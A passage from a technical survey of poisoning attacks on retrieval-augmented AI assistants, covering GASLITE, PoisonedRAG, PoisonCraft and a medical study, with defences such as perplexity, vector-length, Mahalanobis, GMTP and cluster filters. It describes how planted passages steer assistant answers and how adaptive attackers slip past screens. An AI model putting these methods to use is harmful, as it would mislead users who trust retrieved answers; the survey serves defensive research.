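The whole sample therefore reduces to a single target, the centre of the questions' embeddings. With several passages, the attacker divides the questions into groups and aims one passage at the centre of each. These are centres of questions rather than documents, which matters for screening because such a passage may or may not lie far from the other documents, depending on what else the store contains in that region.

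In the main test, the attacker knows the subject of the queries but not their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as mortgages, vaccines and the iPhone. For each subject, they used half of the real search queries to make the poisoned passages and the other half to test them. They added ten poisoned passages to the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. A harder test used 100 poisoned passages against queries on any subject. The table shows the share of test queries for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top ten.

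| Encoder | Similarity | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
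| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

When the attacker knew the exact question, one passage was enough to rank first on all nine encoders. Counting passages in the top ten suits a page of search results, but if an assistant passes only three to five passages to its model, an attacker would presumably find it somewhat harder to get a passage through to the model in a store of this size.

On the one-subject test, GASLITE averaged 61% and the 2023 method 16%. Much of the older method's weakness comes from optimising token sequences that change when they are saved as text and tokenised again. Real attackers can insert only text, so the 2023 success rates, which assume direct control of the tokens, are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against a working system. Contriever, the encoder used in much of the earlier research, is also unusually easy to attack, so a defence tested only on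 Contriever may have faced poisoned passages that were unusually easy to detect.

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that encoders using the dot product are more vulnerable than those using cosine. This holds on average, but the two versions of Contriever account for most of the difference. Arctic and E5, which use cosine, were more vulnerable than ANCE and mMPNet, which use the dot product. Part of the remaining variation correlates with anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to cluster in a narrow range of directions.

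Optimising a passage for a dot-product score doesn't necessarily make its vector noticeably longer either. In the test with one known question, optimisation raised the average score on Contriever from 0.46 for the bare message to 3.45, more than seven times as much. On ANCE the score rose from 698 to 719, or about 3%. Longer vectors can hardly have contributed much to such a small rise, so a length filter on an ANCE store would probably find little.

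### A test on a working assistant

OpenWebUI is a chat application that answers questions from documents the user uploads. Ben-Tov and Sharif uploaded the seven Harry Potter books and kept the default settings, with MiniLM as the encoder and three retrieved passages per answer. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. They inserted ten passages from the earlier experiment at random places in the first book. Each passage opens by calling Harry a self-absorbed hero who doesn't deserve his fame. OpenWebUI then split the books using its own method, and often put poisoned text and ordinary narrative in the same piece.

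The experiment used 20 questions about how Harry comes across in the books. The application retrieved poisoned text for 13 of them (65%) when the planted passages included the optimised text, and for one (5%) when they contained the same message without it. The answers were negative about Harry for 35% of the questions with the optimised passages and for none with the plain message.

MiniLM was one of the more resistant encoders in the larger experiment. The rate is probably higher here because the poisoned passages competed with text from only seven novels instead of 8.8 million passages, even though they had to reach the top three results rather than the top ten. The questions also favoured the attack, since one asked whether Harry is egotistic. Some of the answers counted as negative were fairly mild. One attributed the criticism to the context provided and added that readers' opinions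 vary.

This test did not include a filter. A perplexity filter run on the pieces after splitting would often have scored a mixture of gibberish and J. K. Rowling's prose, with the dilution described above. Running it on the upload before splitting would be worse, because the gibberish would be a tiny part of a whole novel.

In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand to people asking which phone to buy. Their advertisement promised that the phone would delete the user's most important photos. They used E5 and the MS MARCO store, to which they had added 200 passages promoting real brands. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results. Ten optimised versions reached the top ten for 76.2% of the test questions, about the same as the iPhone, whose keywords occur in roughly 115,000 passages.

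### When the attacker knows the filter

Ben-Tov and Sharif then tested the perplexity filter on E5 and the vector length filter on Contriever-MS. They set each threshold at the highest value found in any clean passage, so that neither filter would flag a clean one. Both filters worked well against the original GASLITE passages. To test them against an adaptive attacker, they then gave the attack an extra objective of keeping perplexity or vector length low, depending on the filter.

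Ben-Tov and Sharif tried three adaptive versions of the attack, and all of them kept most of their success after fluency filtering. One used ten optimised tokens instead of 100. The filter's threshold was lenient, because it was set at the highest perplexity in a large collection, which probably belongs to badly garbled text. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. They tuned the most direct version to match the average perplexity of clean passages, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical passage of that kind would also flag about half of the clean ones.

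These passages are fluent only as measured by GPT-2. One refers to a fire lizard and says that Harry Potter has not been in any books. A current language model would presumably detect that this makes no sense, but Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test one, and by 2026 other attacks were producing text that reads normally.

The length filter reduced the attack's success far more, and it flagged no clean passages. On Contriever-MS, unconstrained GASLITE passages reached the top ten for 99.9% of the questions. When GASLITE kept its vectors short enough to pass the filter, that fell to 9.6%. Earlier attacks achieved about 0% against the same filter.

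The two results differ because a filter is harder to evade when it measures something the attack needs in order to be retrieved. On Contriever-MS, a poisoned passage ranks highly in large part because of its length, so shortening it loses most of the score. But gibberish is a by-product of the search, and many reasonably fluent texts seem to have embeddings near the target, so a program that looks for them loses little of the score.

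The comparison is limited because each filter was tested on a different encoder. E5 uses cosine similarity, so the attack on it gained nothing from embedding length, while Contriever-MS is one of the two encoders on which length helps the attack most. A length limit could weaken the attack much less on mMPNet, for instance.

The 9.6% is also not an upper limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an ideal attack by inserting vectors without finding text for them. Each vector pointed exactly at the centre of a group of questions and had a length that 1% of clean passage embeddings exceed. On Contriever-MS, 100 such vectors reached the top ten for 62.0% of questions on any subject. Nobody has shown that text with those embeddings exists. Still, the geometry does not prevent a passage whose embedding has an ordinary length from succeeding, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that better optimisation would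 improve on their result.

A check on embedding length is still worth having for a store that ranks by an unscaled dot product, because it needs only one number per document and an attacker must give up a lot to pass it. It doesn't help a store that uses cosine similarity, such as OpenWebUI with its default encoder.

### The encoders of 2026

Many newer encoders are adapted from large language models. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the one-subject test, with ten passages, on three recent encoders that all use cosine. GASLITE reached the top ten for 53.5% of questions on GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% on Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters), and 20.3% on Stella (1.5 billion). The five older cosine encoders average about 52%, so the first two results are not unusual. Stella resisted the attack better than all nine of the older encoders, though Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that an attack tuned for larger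 models would be more effective. When the attack targeted one known question, GASLITE reached the top ten every time on all three recent encoders.

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) find that encoders based on language models resist poisoned passages better than the older type of encoder, even when the attacker has the encoder's weights. Larger models in the Qwen3 family also tend to be more robust. However, their test seems to build on the attack from 2023, and GASLITE beat that attack on every encoder where Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the two. Some of the resistance may therefore disappear against a better optimiser.

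In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) made strings that no reader could mistake for a passage. Each is 256 characters long, mostly punctuation, and targets a single question without containing any of its significant words. The search that produces them needs only the encoder's similarity scores, not its weights. Gupta tested five encoders on seven collections and compared each string with the best passage that human judges had marked as relevant. The strings had the higher average score in 32 of the 35 combinations of encoder and collection, and in 28 their median rank in the whole collection was first.

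Recent encoders were also vulnerable. On Qwen3-Embedding, the string scored higher than the best relevant passage for between 42.2% and 95.3% of questions, depending on the collection, and on BGE-M3 for between 19.1% and 94.9%. The collections were small, with 3,633 to 57,600 documents, and the strings carry no message. Gupta did not test a filter, but even a crude fluency check should catch an unadapted attack like this one, because the strings contain practically no dictionary words. The experiment is better evidence about encoders than about attackers, as it shows that a text can have a very high similarity score without meaning anything.

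Encoders that keep a separate vector for every token have done somewhat better. With ColBERTv2, one such encoder, the relevant passage had the higher average score in five of Gupta's seven collections. Zhong and colleagues attacked its predecessor, ColBERT, with fifty passages of 250 tokens each and reached the top 20 for 20.1% of questions.

Optimised passages also tend to work only on the encoder they were made for. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% between similar encoders and no success between different families. Gupta found limited transfer, and Li and colleagues found that passages made for one encoder were largely ineffective on others. GASLITE passages sometimes transferred between related encoders, such as E5 and Arctic, which Snowflake made by training E5 further. A store therefore has some protection if the attacker cannot guess its encoder, but very little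 if it uses an application's default.

Keeping an encoder's weights private doesn't guarantee protection, since Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, report a successful attack on a proprietary OpenAI encoder. The poor transfer between encoder families might help with screening. A defender could embed each new document with a second, unrelated encoder and look for documents that match many questions under one encoder and hardly any under the other. None of these papers tests this method, and an attacker who knew both encoders could optimise for both.

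## Comparing new documents with a trusted set: the medical question-answering study

An attacker who knows roughly what people will ask can write an effective poisoned document without a program to optimise the text. A document that contains the question will usually rank highly for it, almost regardless of what else it contains, and all of it can be fluent. Xian and colleagues (ICML 2025) measured how well this attack works in medical question answering. They also studied where such documents lie among the embeddings, and used the results to build a screen that compares each new document with a trusted set of clean ones.

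### 225 combinations

Every poisoned document in the main test was a question followed by a short piece of planted text. Xian and colleagues tested 225 combinations of three collections, three encoders, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text. The collections were about 126,000 passages from 18 medical textbooks, 301,000 passages from the clinical reference StatPearls, and a random two million of the 23.9 million abstracts in PubMed. The encoders were Contriever, SPECTER (made for scientific papers) and MedCPT (made for biomedical text).

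The planted texts were invented personal details and diagnoses, and false passages that the PoisonedRAG method had generated for three sets of general questions. Much of this is unrelated to medicine. One text contains a student's email address and phone number, and another contains the false claim that the Dutch wear purple on their national holiday.

An attack succeeded if the poisoned document was among the top two results for its question. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. The table shows the rates for the textbook collection, averaged over the five kinds of planted text.

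| Question set | Average question length (tokens) | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-US | 177 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 82% | 85% | 65% |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 17 | 95% | 97% | 62% |

PubMedQA has the second-shortest questions in Xian and colleagues' own statistics, which contradicts their suggestion that the attack does well there because the questions are much longer than the others. Length probably does help the attack on MedQA-US, where the questions are long case histories and the planted text is therefore only a small part of each document. But with MedCPT and SPECTER, the attack did better on BioASQ, which has the shortest questions, than on MMLU-Med.

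The researchers also conclude that the attack works about equally well on all three collections. But for MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 success rates on StatPearls match those on PubMed to two decimal places, although the PubMed sample is more than six times as large. Separate experiments would rarely agree so often, so the comparison between these two collections deserves little weight.

The attacker does not need the exact wording of a question. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before the search, the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time in 32 of 45 combinations, and the lowest rate was 52%. This test left out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two question sets on which attacks against Contriever had succeeded least often.

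### Why the planted text barely lowers the score

Let q be the question, p the planted text and E the encoder. Adding p to q moves the embedding by some amount δ:

δ = E(q + p) − E(q)

The document's dot product with the question is then

E(q) · E(q + p) = ‖E(q)‖² + E(q) · δ

The first term is the question's score against itself. If δ is perpendicular to E(q), the second term is zero and the planted text does not lower the score. Xian and colleagues found that δ is close to perpendicular to E(q) when the embeddings of q and p are nearly perpendicular to each other, and they call this property orthogonal augmentation.

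They measured it by adding three sets of other texts to MedQA questions. With Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and the added text changed the product by only 0.05 to 0.13. The angle between δ and the question's embedding averaged between 92.5° and 99.1°. With MedCPT, the product was 88.8, the change 0.42 to 1.64 and the angle 95.9° to 98.9°. (An angle above 90° means that the product falls slightly, though the paper prints the changes as positive numbers.)

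Adding the second text changed the product by less than 5%. If the embedding of the combined text were the average of the two texts' embeddings, adding a text with a perpendicular embedding would have halved the product.

The stated condition doesn't seem to explain the result, either. With MedCPT, the dot product between the questions and even the least similar set of added texts was 62.5, about 70% of a question's dot product with itself. If the vectors have similar lengths, they are about 45° apart, which is far from perpendicular, yet δ was still nearly perpendicular. The evidence therefore supports orthogonal augmentation better as a description of these encoders' behavior than as an explanation for it.

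A perpendicular shift lowers the cosine because it makes the vector longer without moving it further in the question's direction. If δ is as long as the question's embedding, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71 while the dot product stays the same. Xian and colleagues ranked documents by dot product, so their explanation applies most directly to stores that do the same.

A poisoned document also has to outrank the clean ones, which are surprisingly far from the question. With Contriever, the five best clean textbook passages were on average 69° to 72° from the question, depending on the question set, and their dot products with the question were only 15 to 28% of the question's dot product with itself. With MedCPT, the clean passages were closer, at 41° to 53°, and their dot products were 45 to 69% of the question's own. A document whose dot product with the question nearly matches the question's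 own would therefore score well above the clean passages with either model.

This account fits long questions better than short ones. The measurements of δ used MedQA, where the attack almost never failed. On BioASQ with Contriever, a question's product with itself averaged 4.4 and its product with the clean passages averaged 1.02. A perpendicular shift should therefore have left the poisoned document ranked first nearly every time, but the document missed the top two in 38% of cases. Presumably the planted text outweighs a 17-token question and moves the embedding away from the question as well as perpendicular to it.

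### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a question has the embedding (2, 0, 0). The clean documents that answer questions of this kind centre on (0.7, 1.9, 0), about 70° away, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 along the three axes and no correlation between them. The attacker's document is the question plus a sideways shift of 1, which gives (2, 0, 1). Its Mahalanobis distance from the clean documents is

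√[ (1.3 / 0.2)² + (−1.9 / 0.5)² + (1 / 0.1)² ] ≈ 12.5

| Text | Dot product with the question | Cosine with the question | Vector length | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean document | 1.4 | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0 |
| Poisoned document | 4.0 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 12.5 |
| The question alone | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.5 |

The poisoned document ranks far above the clean ones by both dot product and cosine. Its length is unremarkable, since a clean document at (0.7, 2.4, 0) has a length of 2.5. But if the clean embeddings follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a Mahalanobis distance below about 2.8, so the poisoned document's distance of 12.5 is extreme.

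The question by itself also scores 7.5, although it contains no planted text. A question and a reference passage are different kinds of text, and in this example their embeddings differ accordingly. Much of what the screen detects may therefore be the copied question.

### Building the anchor set

The defence starts with a list of questions the operator wants to protect. The operator collects clean documents associated with those questions. Xian and colleagues call these documents the anchor set, and the operator computes a single mean and covariance matrix from all their embeddings. The screen then computes each new document's squared Mahalanobis distance from the anchor set and flags the document if that distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the anchors' own distances.

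Estimating the covariance is the hard part. Encoders of this type usually produce vectors of 768 numbers, so the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. An operator who protects 100 questions and finds five clean documents for each has at most 500 anchors, and 500 points can vary around their mean along at most 499 directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 269, the sample variance is zero. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and any departure in those directions would count as infinitely unusual.

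Xian and colleagues handle this with shrinkage of strength β, which gives each of the 269 empty directions a variance of β times the average. They choose β by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the score on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible, but it adds no information about the directions in which the anchors don't vary. Suppose that clean embeddings vary equally in all 768 directions, with a variance of 1, and that β is 0.01. Each of the 269 empty directions then adds about 1 / 0.01 = 100 to a new clean document's squared distance, or about 26,900 in total. These directions add nothing to the anchors' own scores, which average only about 500. A threshold based on those scores would flag practically every new clean document.

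Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still raise the false-positive rate. An operator can keep that rate close to the intended one by setting the threshold on clean documents not used in the estimate. Using more anchors also helps. The smallest question set in the medical study has 500 questions, which would give up to 2,500 anchors at five documents per question.

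The detection rate depended little on β. On the textbooks, it was 99% for β between 0.001 and 0.01 and 97–98% at 0.2. On PubMed, it fell from 99% to 95–96%. Xian and colleagues attribute the decline to the covariance matrix becoming rounder and losing information about how the clean documents vary. However, a small β raises the scores of new clean documents as well as poisoned ones, so detection rates alone aren't enough to choose the best value.

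### Detection rates

Xian and colleagues compared their screen with a filter based on vector length, using the same attacks and all three collections. They report most of the results as bounds.

| Encoder | Collections | Vector-length filter | Mahalanobis screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | Textbooks, StatPearls, PubMed | Below 50% | Above 98% |
| SPECTER | Textbooks, StatPearls, PubMed | Below 50% | Above 98% |
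| Contriever | Textbooks, StatPearls, PubMed | Above 95% | Above 95% |

They suggest that the vector-length filter works with Contriever because that encoder gives longer texts longer vectors, and the poisoned documents differed in text length from the clean ones. If so, the filter was roughly measuring text length, and an attacker could get past it by adding or removing words. The optimised passages of Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, needed long vectors to rank highly on Contriever.

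The MedCPT results also cast some doubt on the reasoning behind the screen. Xian and colleagues argue that clean documents tend to be perpendicular to the question while poisoned ones stay near it, so the two groups must be roughly perpendicular to each other. With Contriever, the clean passages are about 70° from the question, which is arguably close enough to perpendicular. With MedCPT they are only 41° to 53° away, yet the screen caught more than 98% of the poisoned documents. The screen evidently works without a right angle, as long as the difference between the two groups is large compared with the spread of the clean documents in that direction.

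The study reports detection rates but no false-positive rate measured on clean documents outside the anchor set. Even at the intended 5% false-positive rate, an operator screening 1,000 clean documents a day would have to review 50 of them.

### Copied questions

Every poisoned document in the main test contained a question from the protected list. Xian and colleagues also ran their screen against PoisonedRAG and caught more than 95% of its documents. Kumar and Sahaym point out that PoisonedRAG's released code also puts the target question at the start of every passage, so this second test is not fully independent of the first.

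Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but RAGuard, a filter that uses perplexity and similarity to the query, missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1% with the question included. They didn't test the Mahalanobis screen of Xian and colleagues, which might miss fewer. But in the three-dimensional example, the copied question alone accounts for a distance of 7.5, and a poisoned passage without it would lose much of that distance.

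The screen is also likely to flag harmless documents. A hospital's FAQ page, like the poisoned documents, consists of questions followed by text, and anchors taken from textbooks would give the screen little basis for treating it as normal. Adding such pages to the anchor set would reduce these false alarms but would probably also make copied questions look less unusual.

### Known questions and clean anchors

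Xian and colleagues acknowledge that their defence covers only a fixed list of questions. In their experiments, the attacker targeted questions on that list. An operator can draw up a reasonable list for a narrow service, such as one that answers questions about drug doses, but can hardly do so for a general assistant.

A screen applied to every document could also flag honest ones on other subjects. A page about hospital parking, for example, may lie far from every medical anchor. The operator could avoid flagging such a page by testing only documents that rank highly for a protected question. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) raises a related difficulty, that relevant clean documents can be hard to tell from poisoned ones by their embeddings alone.

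The method can fail completely on a varied collection. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on poisoned agent memory, used a Mahalanobis score as a baseline on 1,000 stored memories. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.69 across three attacks, and its threshold flagged 96.4% of the clean entries. The paper attributes this to the diversity of the memories, which prevents the score from separating poisoned entries from unusual clean ones.

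The anchors also have to be clean, so collecting them from a store that an attacker may already have poisoned is risky. If the attacker has added one document per question and the operator uses the five best results for each question as anchors, up to 20% of the anchors are poisoned. If these have the highest scores, the 95th percentile falls among them and the threshold lets most similar documents through. Poisoned anchors also move the mean towards the poisoned documents and increase the measured spread in their direction. In the three-dimensional example, if one anchor in twenty were a copy of the poisoned document, that document's distance would fall from 12.5 to 4.1. The operator therefore needs anchors from a source the attacker could not write to, such as licensed textbooks or a copy of the store that staff have checked.

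Xian and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the screen. With Contriever, a question's dot product with itself is roughly four to seven times its product with the best clean passages, but a poisoned document only has to score slightly higher than those passages to be retrieved. An attacker who knew about the screen could therefore give up most of that difference in score to make a document look more like the anchors. A false passage written in the style of a textbook, without a copied question, may already be close to the anchors.

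## Plausible false documents: PoisonedRAG and its detectors

PoisonedRAG is the standard example of an attack that uses ordinary prose, and it supplied test documents for several of the studies above. Zou and colleagues, who presented it at USENIX Security in 2025, had a language model write short passages, each supporting one false answer to one question. One example is a news item in which Tim Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI. In the simpler version, the attacker puts the question in front of the passage and needs no access to the store, the encoder or the model that answers. The other version replaces the copied question with text optimised against a copy of the encoder.

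### Five passages per question

The main test used 100 factual questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which use Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO, which uses web pages. Zou and colleagues added five poisoned passages per question, and the system retrieved five results with Contriever. They counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's response. The table gives results for the simpler version of the attack, and its last column shows the results when they added the false passage without the copied question.

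| Collection | Clean passages | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, range over eight models | False passage alone, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% | 57% |

Papers usually cite this result as 90% success with five documents among millions. The last column matters more for screening, because the copied question is one of the easiest things to detect. Without the copied question, poisoned passages made up only 48% of the retrieved results on Natural Questions and 36% on MS MARCO, but the attack still worked on more than half of the questions. On HotpotQA they made up 99% of the results, presumably because its questions combine several facts and few legitimate passages match all of them.

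The success rates also depend on the model, and all eight models date from 2023 or earlier. *GuardRAG* reran the attack with the same released passages but retrieved ten results instead of five. With five poisoned passages in the context, Llama-2-13B gave the false answer to 77–87% of the questions, depending on the collection, and GPT-4o gave it to 23–40%.

Zou and colleagues tried four defences, including rephrasing the user's question before the search, which lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, because the language model had worded each poisoned passage differently. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, only about 10% were poisoned, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

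The fourth defence, a perplexity filter, could not catch most of the poisoned passages without also flagging a large share of the clean ones. That result is plausible for fluent text, but the details of the test are unclear. Zou and colleagues write that they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base, a tokeniser. It splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities to them, so they must also have used a language model.

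Screening for long vectors or for hubs (passages retrieved by many unrelated questions) would not stop the attack either. It worked about equally well when the store ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it does not depend on long vectors. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, only 0.3% of them retrieved a poisoned passage.

### What one passage looks like to an outlier score

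GuardRAG's measurements show that poisoned passages differ little from clean ones on the features an outlier score uses. They cover both versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack, *POISONCRAFT* (2025), whose passages combine a fixed template with common keywords and a short optimised string. PoisonCraft is meant to work without knowledge of users' questions or even their topics, but in these tests each passage targeted a known question.

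The table gives average distances between retrieved passages, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. Identical embeddings are 0 apart, and perpendicular ones are about 1.41 apart.

| Attack | Collection | Poisoned to poisoned | Clean to clean | Poisoned to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
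| PoisonedRAG, copied question | MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised text | Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised text | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised text | MS MARCO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| PoisonCraft | Natural Questions | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| PoisonCraft | HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PoisonCraft | MS MARCO | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

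A score that compares one new passage with clean ones depends on the last two columns. When PoisonedRAG's passages included a copied question, they were 6% further from the clean passages on Natural Questions than the clean passages were from each other, and 14% further on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO they were closer, so the average poisoned passage would have had a lower outlier score than the average clean one. These comparisons involve only passages retrieved for the same question. The differences would matter even less in a comparison with a whole store, where most passages are about something else.

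*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* makes the same point with a plot of 100 questions and the five clean and five poisoned passages most relevant to each. Both kinds of passage lie close to the questions. But the plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and groups that overlap in two dimensions can be separate in others. Mahalanobis distance gave near-perfect results in the medical study, for example, though copied questions probably helped there.

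### Testing the words that earn the score

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, tests the text instead of the vector. It runs after retrieval, because it needs the question:

1. For each token in a retrieved passage, the filter calculates how strongly a small change to that token would change the passage's similarity to the question. It keeps up to ten tokens with the largest effect.
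2. It hides these tokens one at a time and has BERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, estimate the probability of the original token.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the passage if the average is below a threshold.

The threshold is one tenth of the average score of 1,000 passages known to be relevant. With the DPR encoder on Natural Questions, that average was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225. Ordinary clean passages averaged about 0.18 and optimised PoisonedRAG passages about 0.0002. Ordinary text dilutes perplexity but not this score, because the score covers only words that contribute strongly to the ranking.

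Across three collections and two encoders, GMTP removed 98.7 to 100% of the PoisonedRAG passages, and a perplexity filter did just as well, at 99.6 to 100%. The filter's success seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, but the passages in the GMTP tests began with about 30 tokens of gibberish, while Zou and colleagues started their optimisation from the question and so probably kept more of its wording. GMTP did better than the filter against AdvDecoding, an attack that produces more fluent text. It caught 97 to 100% of those passages, while the filter caught between 2% and 87%, depending on the collection and encoder.

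The filter also removed about 4 to 5% of clean passages when there was no attack, apparently including a disproportionate number of useful ones. With Contriever on MS MARCO, ranking quality (a score that reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first) fell from 0.515 to 0.386. On Natural Questions, it fell only from 0.488 to 0.452.

The GMTP tests did not include the simpler version of PoisonedRAG, and the paper acknowledges that naturally written false documents may get through. An experiment with a single optimised token in each passage gives some idea of how the filter might perform on them. The filter removed 50% of the retrieved poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 57% on MS MARCO and 70% on HotpotQA. The retriever still returned between 177 and 396 of the 1,000 poisoned passages, mostly because the false statements were relevant. With no optimised token, the least probable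 words would mostly be names and technical terms, which genuine passages also contain.

### Scoring the retrieved set

A 2026 master's thesis at South Dakota State University tests two embedding-based scores on retrieved documents. The first is a local Mahalanobis distance, which uses the formula given earlier but takes the mean and covariance from a small neighbourhood of passages instead of a whole collection. This avoids comparing passages on unrelated subjects, such as a recipe and case law. However, with so few passages, the covariance is even harder to estimate than with the medical anchor set, and poisoned neighbours distort the score just as poisoned anchors would.

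The second score uses spectral analysis, which looks for tightly connected groups. The retrieved passages become the points of a graph, and each link between two points has a weight equal to their similarity. Writing the weights as a matrix W, with zeros on the diagonal, one can look for a vector v that W only stretches:

W v = λ v

Such a vector is an eigenvector, and the one with the largest λ gives large values to points with strong links to other strongly linked points. Suppose three of five passages are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.3. This eigenvector then gives each poisoned passage a value of 2 and each clean one a value of 1, with λ = 2.1. (For a poisoned passage, 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.2, which is 2.1 × 2.) Other forms of spectral analysis apply the same principle with several eigenvectors or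 a modified matrix.

The thesis used Contriever on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Spectral analysis did best against PoisonedRAG, with an AUROC of 0.80 on Natural Questions. Local Mahalanobis distance did best against PoisonCraft, with AUROCs of 0.88 on Natural Questions and 0.80 on HotpotQA.

GuardRAG's distances partly explain this pattern. On these two collections, PoisonCraft's passages are further from the clean ones than PoisonedRAG's are, which should help a distance score. But they are also closer to each other, which should have made them easier than PoisonedRAG's for spectral analysis to find. Spectral analysis evidently still did not outperform the distance score. GuardRAG used a different encoder, which may explain the mismatch.

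For someone reviewing flagged documents, 0.80 is not very good. If a reviewer sorted 1,000 passages from most to least suspicious and ten of them were poisoned, the average poisoned passage would rank below about 200 clean ones.

A rough conversion from AUROC to recall is possible if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread:

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
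|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.88 | 25% | 51% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 75% | 85% |

Real scores rarely follow this model exactly, and a detector that picks out a tight group may have much better recall at low false-positive rates than the table suggests. The thesis reports that spectral analysis reduced PoisonedRAG's success the most, with few false positives. It also compares both scores with the meaning-based filter from Yao, Zhang and colleagues' *EcoSafeRAG*, which examines individual sentences and the diversity of their context. That filter flagged more clean passages than the embedding scores did.

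### Passages that resemble each other

Five passages that all argue for the same false answer have to repeat much of the same content. This repetition is the strongest signal in GuardRAG's table, where PoisonedRAG's passages that include a copy of the question are 0.35 to 0.38 apart and clean passages are 0.65 to 0.68 apart. The pattern held in 896 of the 900 retrieved sets, and all four exceptions came from the optimised version of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO.

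GuardRAG turns this into a filter that runs after retrieval. It fetches ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. The distance at which passages count as belonging together depends on the question. To set it, the filter lists each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, finds the largest gap in the sorted list and places the cut-off in the middle, subject to an upper limit. Each cluster of at least three passages then gets a score:

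S = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) / σ

Here q is the question's embedding, μ the centre of the cluster, n the number of passages in it and σ their average distance from the centre. The filter removes the highest-scoring cluster, the one that best combines relevance, size and tightness.

When the retrieved set contained five poisoned passages, the filter removed 95 to 100% of the PoisonedRAG passages that contained a copied question and 3 to 10% of the clean passages. The attack's success rate, averaged over six models, fell to 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO.

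However, relevance, size and tightness are also what one would expect of several good sources that agree. One of the failures in the paper concerns the county of Macungie, a town in Pennsylvania. The ten retrieved passages consisted of five false ones naming Montgomery County, four honest ones about places in Lehigh County and an advertisement for flats. Two of the honest passages were 0.31 apart, closer than any two of the false ones. The filter put all nine passages about the county into one cluster and removed it, which left the model with only the advertisement. (The model still gave the right answer, presumably from its training data.)

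A more systematic test added honest paraphrases of correct passages to stores with no attack. The filter removed 36% of the clean passages, and answer accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% without the added paraphrases. The figure of 896 out of 900 therefore overstates how distinctive the signal is. The clean passages in that comparison included irrelevant results, which naturally lie far apart. A comparison with honest passages that agree on an answer would be harder for the filter and more relevant to a store with good coverage of a subject.

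An attacker can also vary the passages. In one test, the attacker split the five passages into two groups with different content, but the filter still removed 99% of them, so the groups were evidently still close enough to form one cluster. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used the filter's output to choose five that were less concentrated. The filter then removed 72%, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, down from 77% with no defence.

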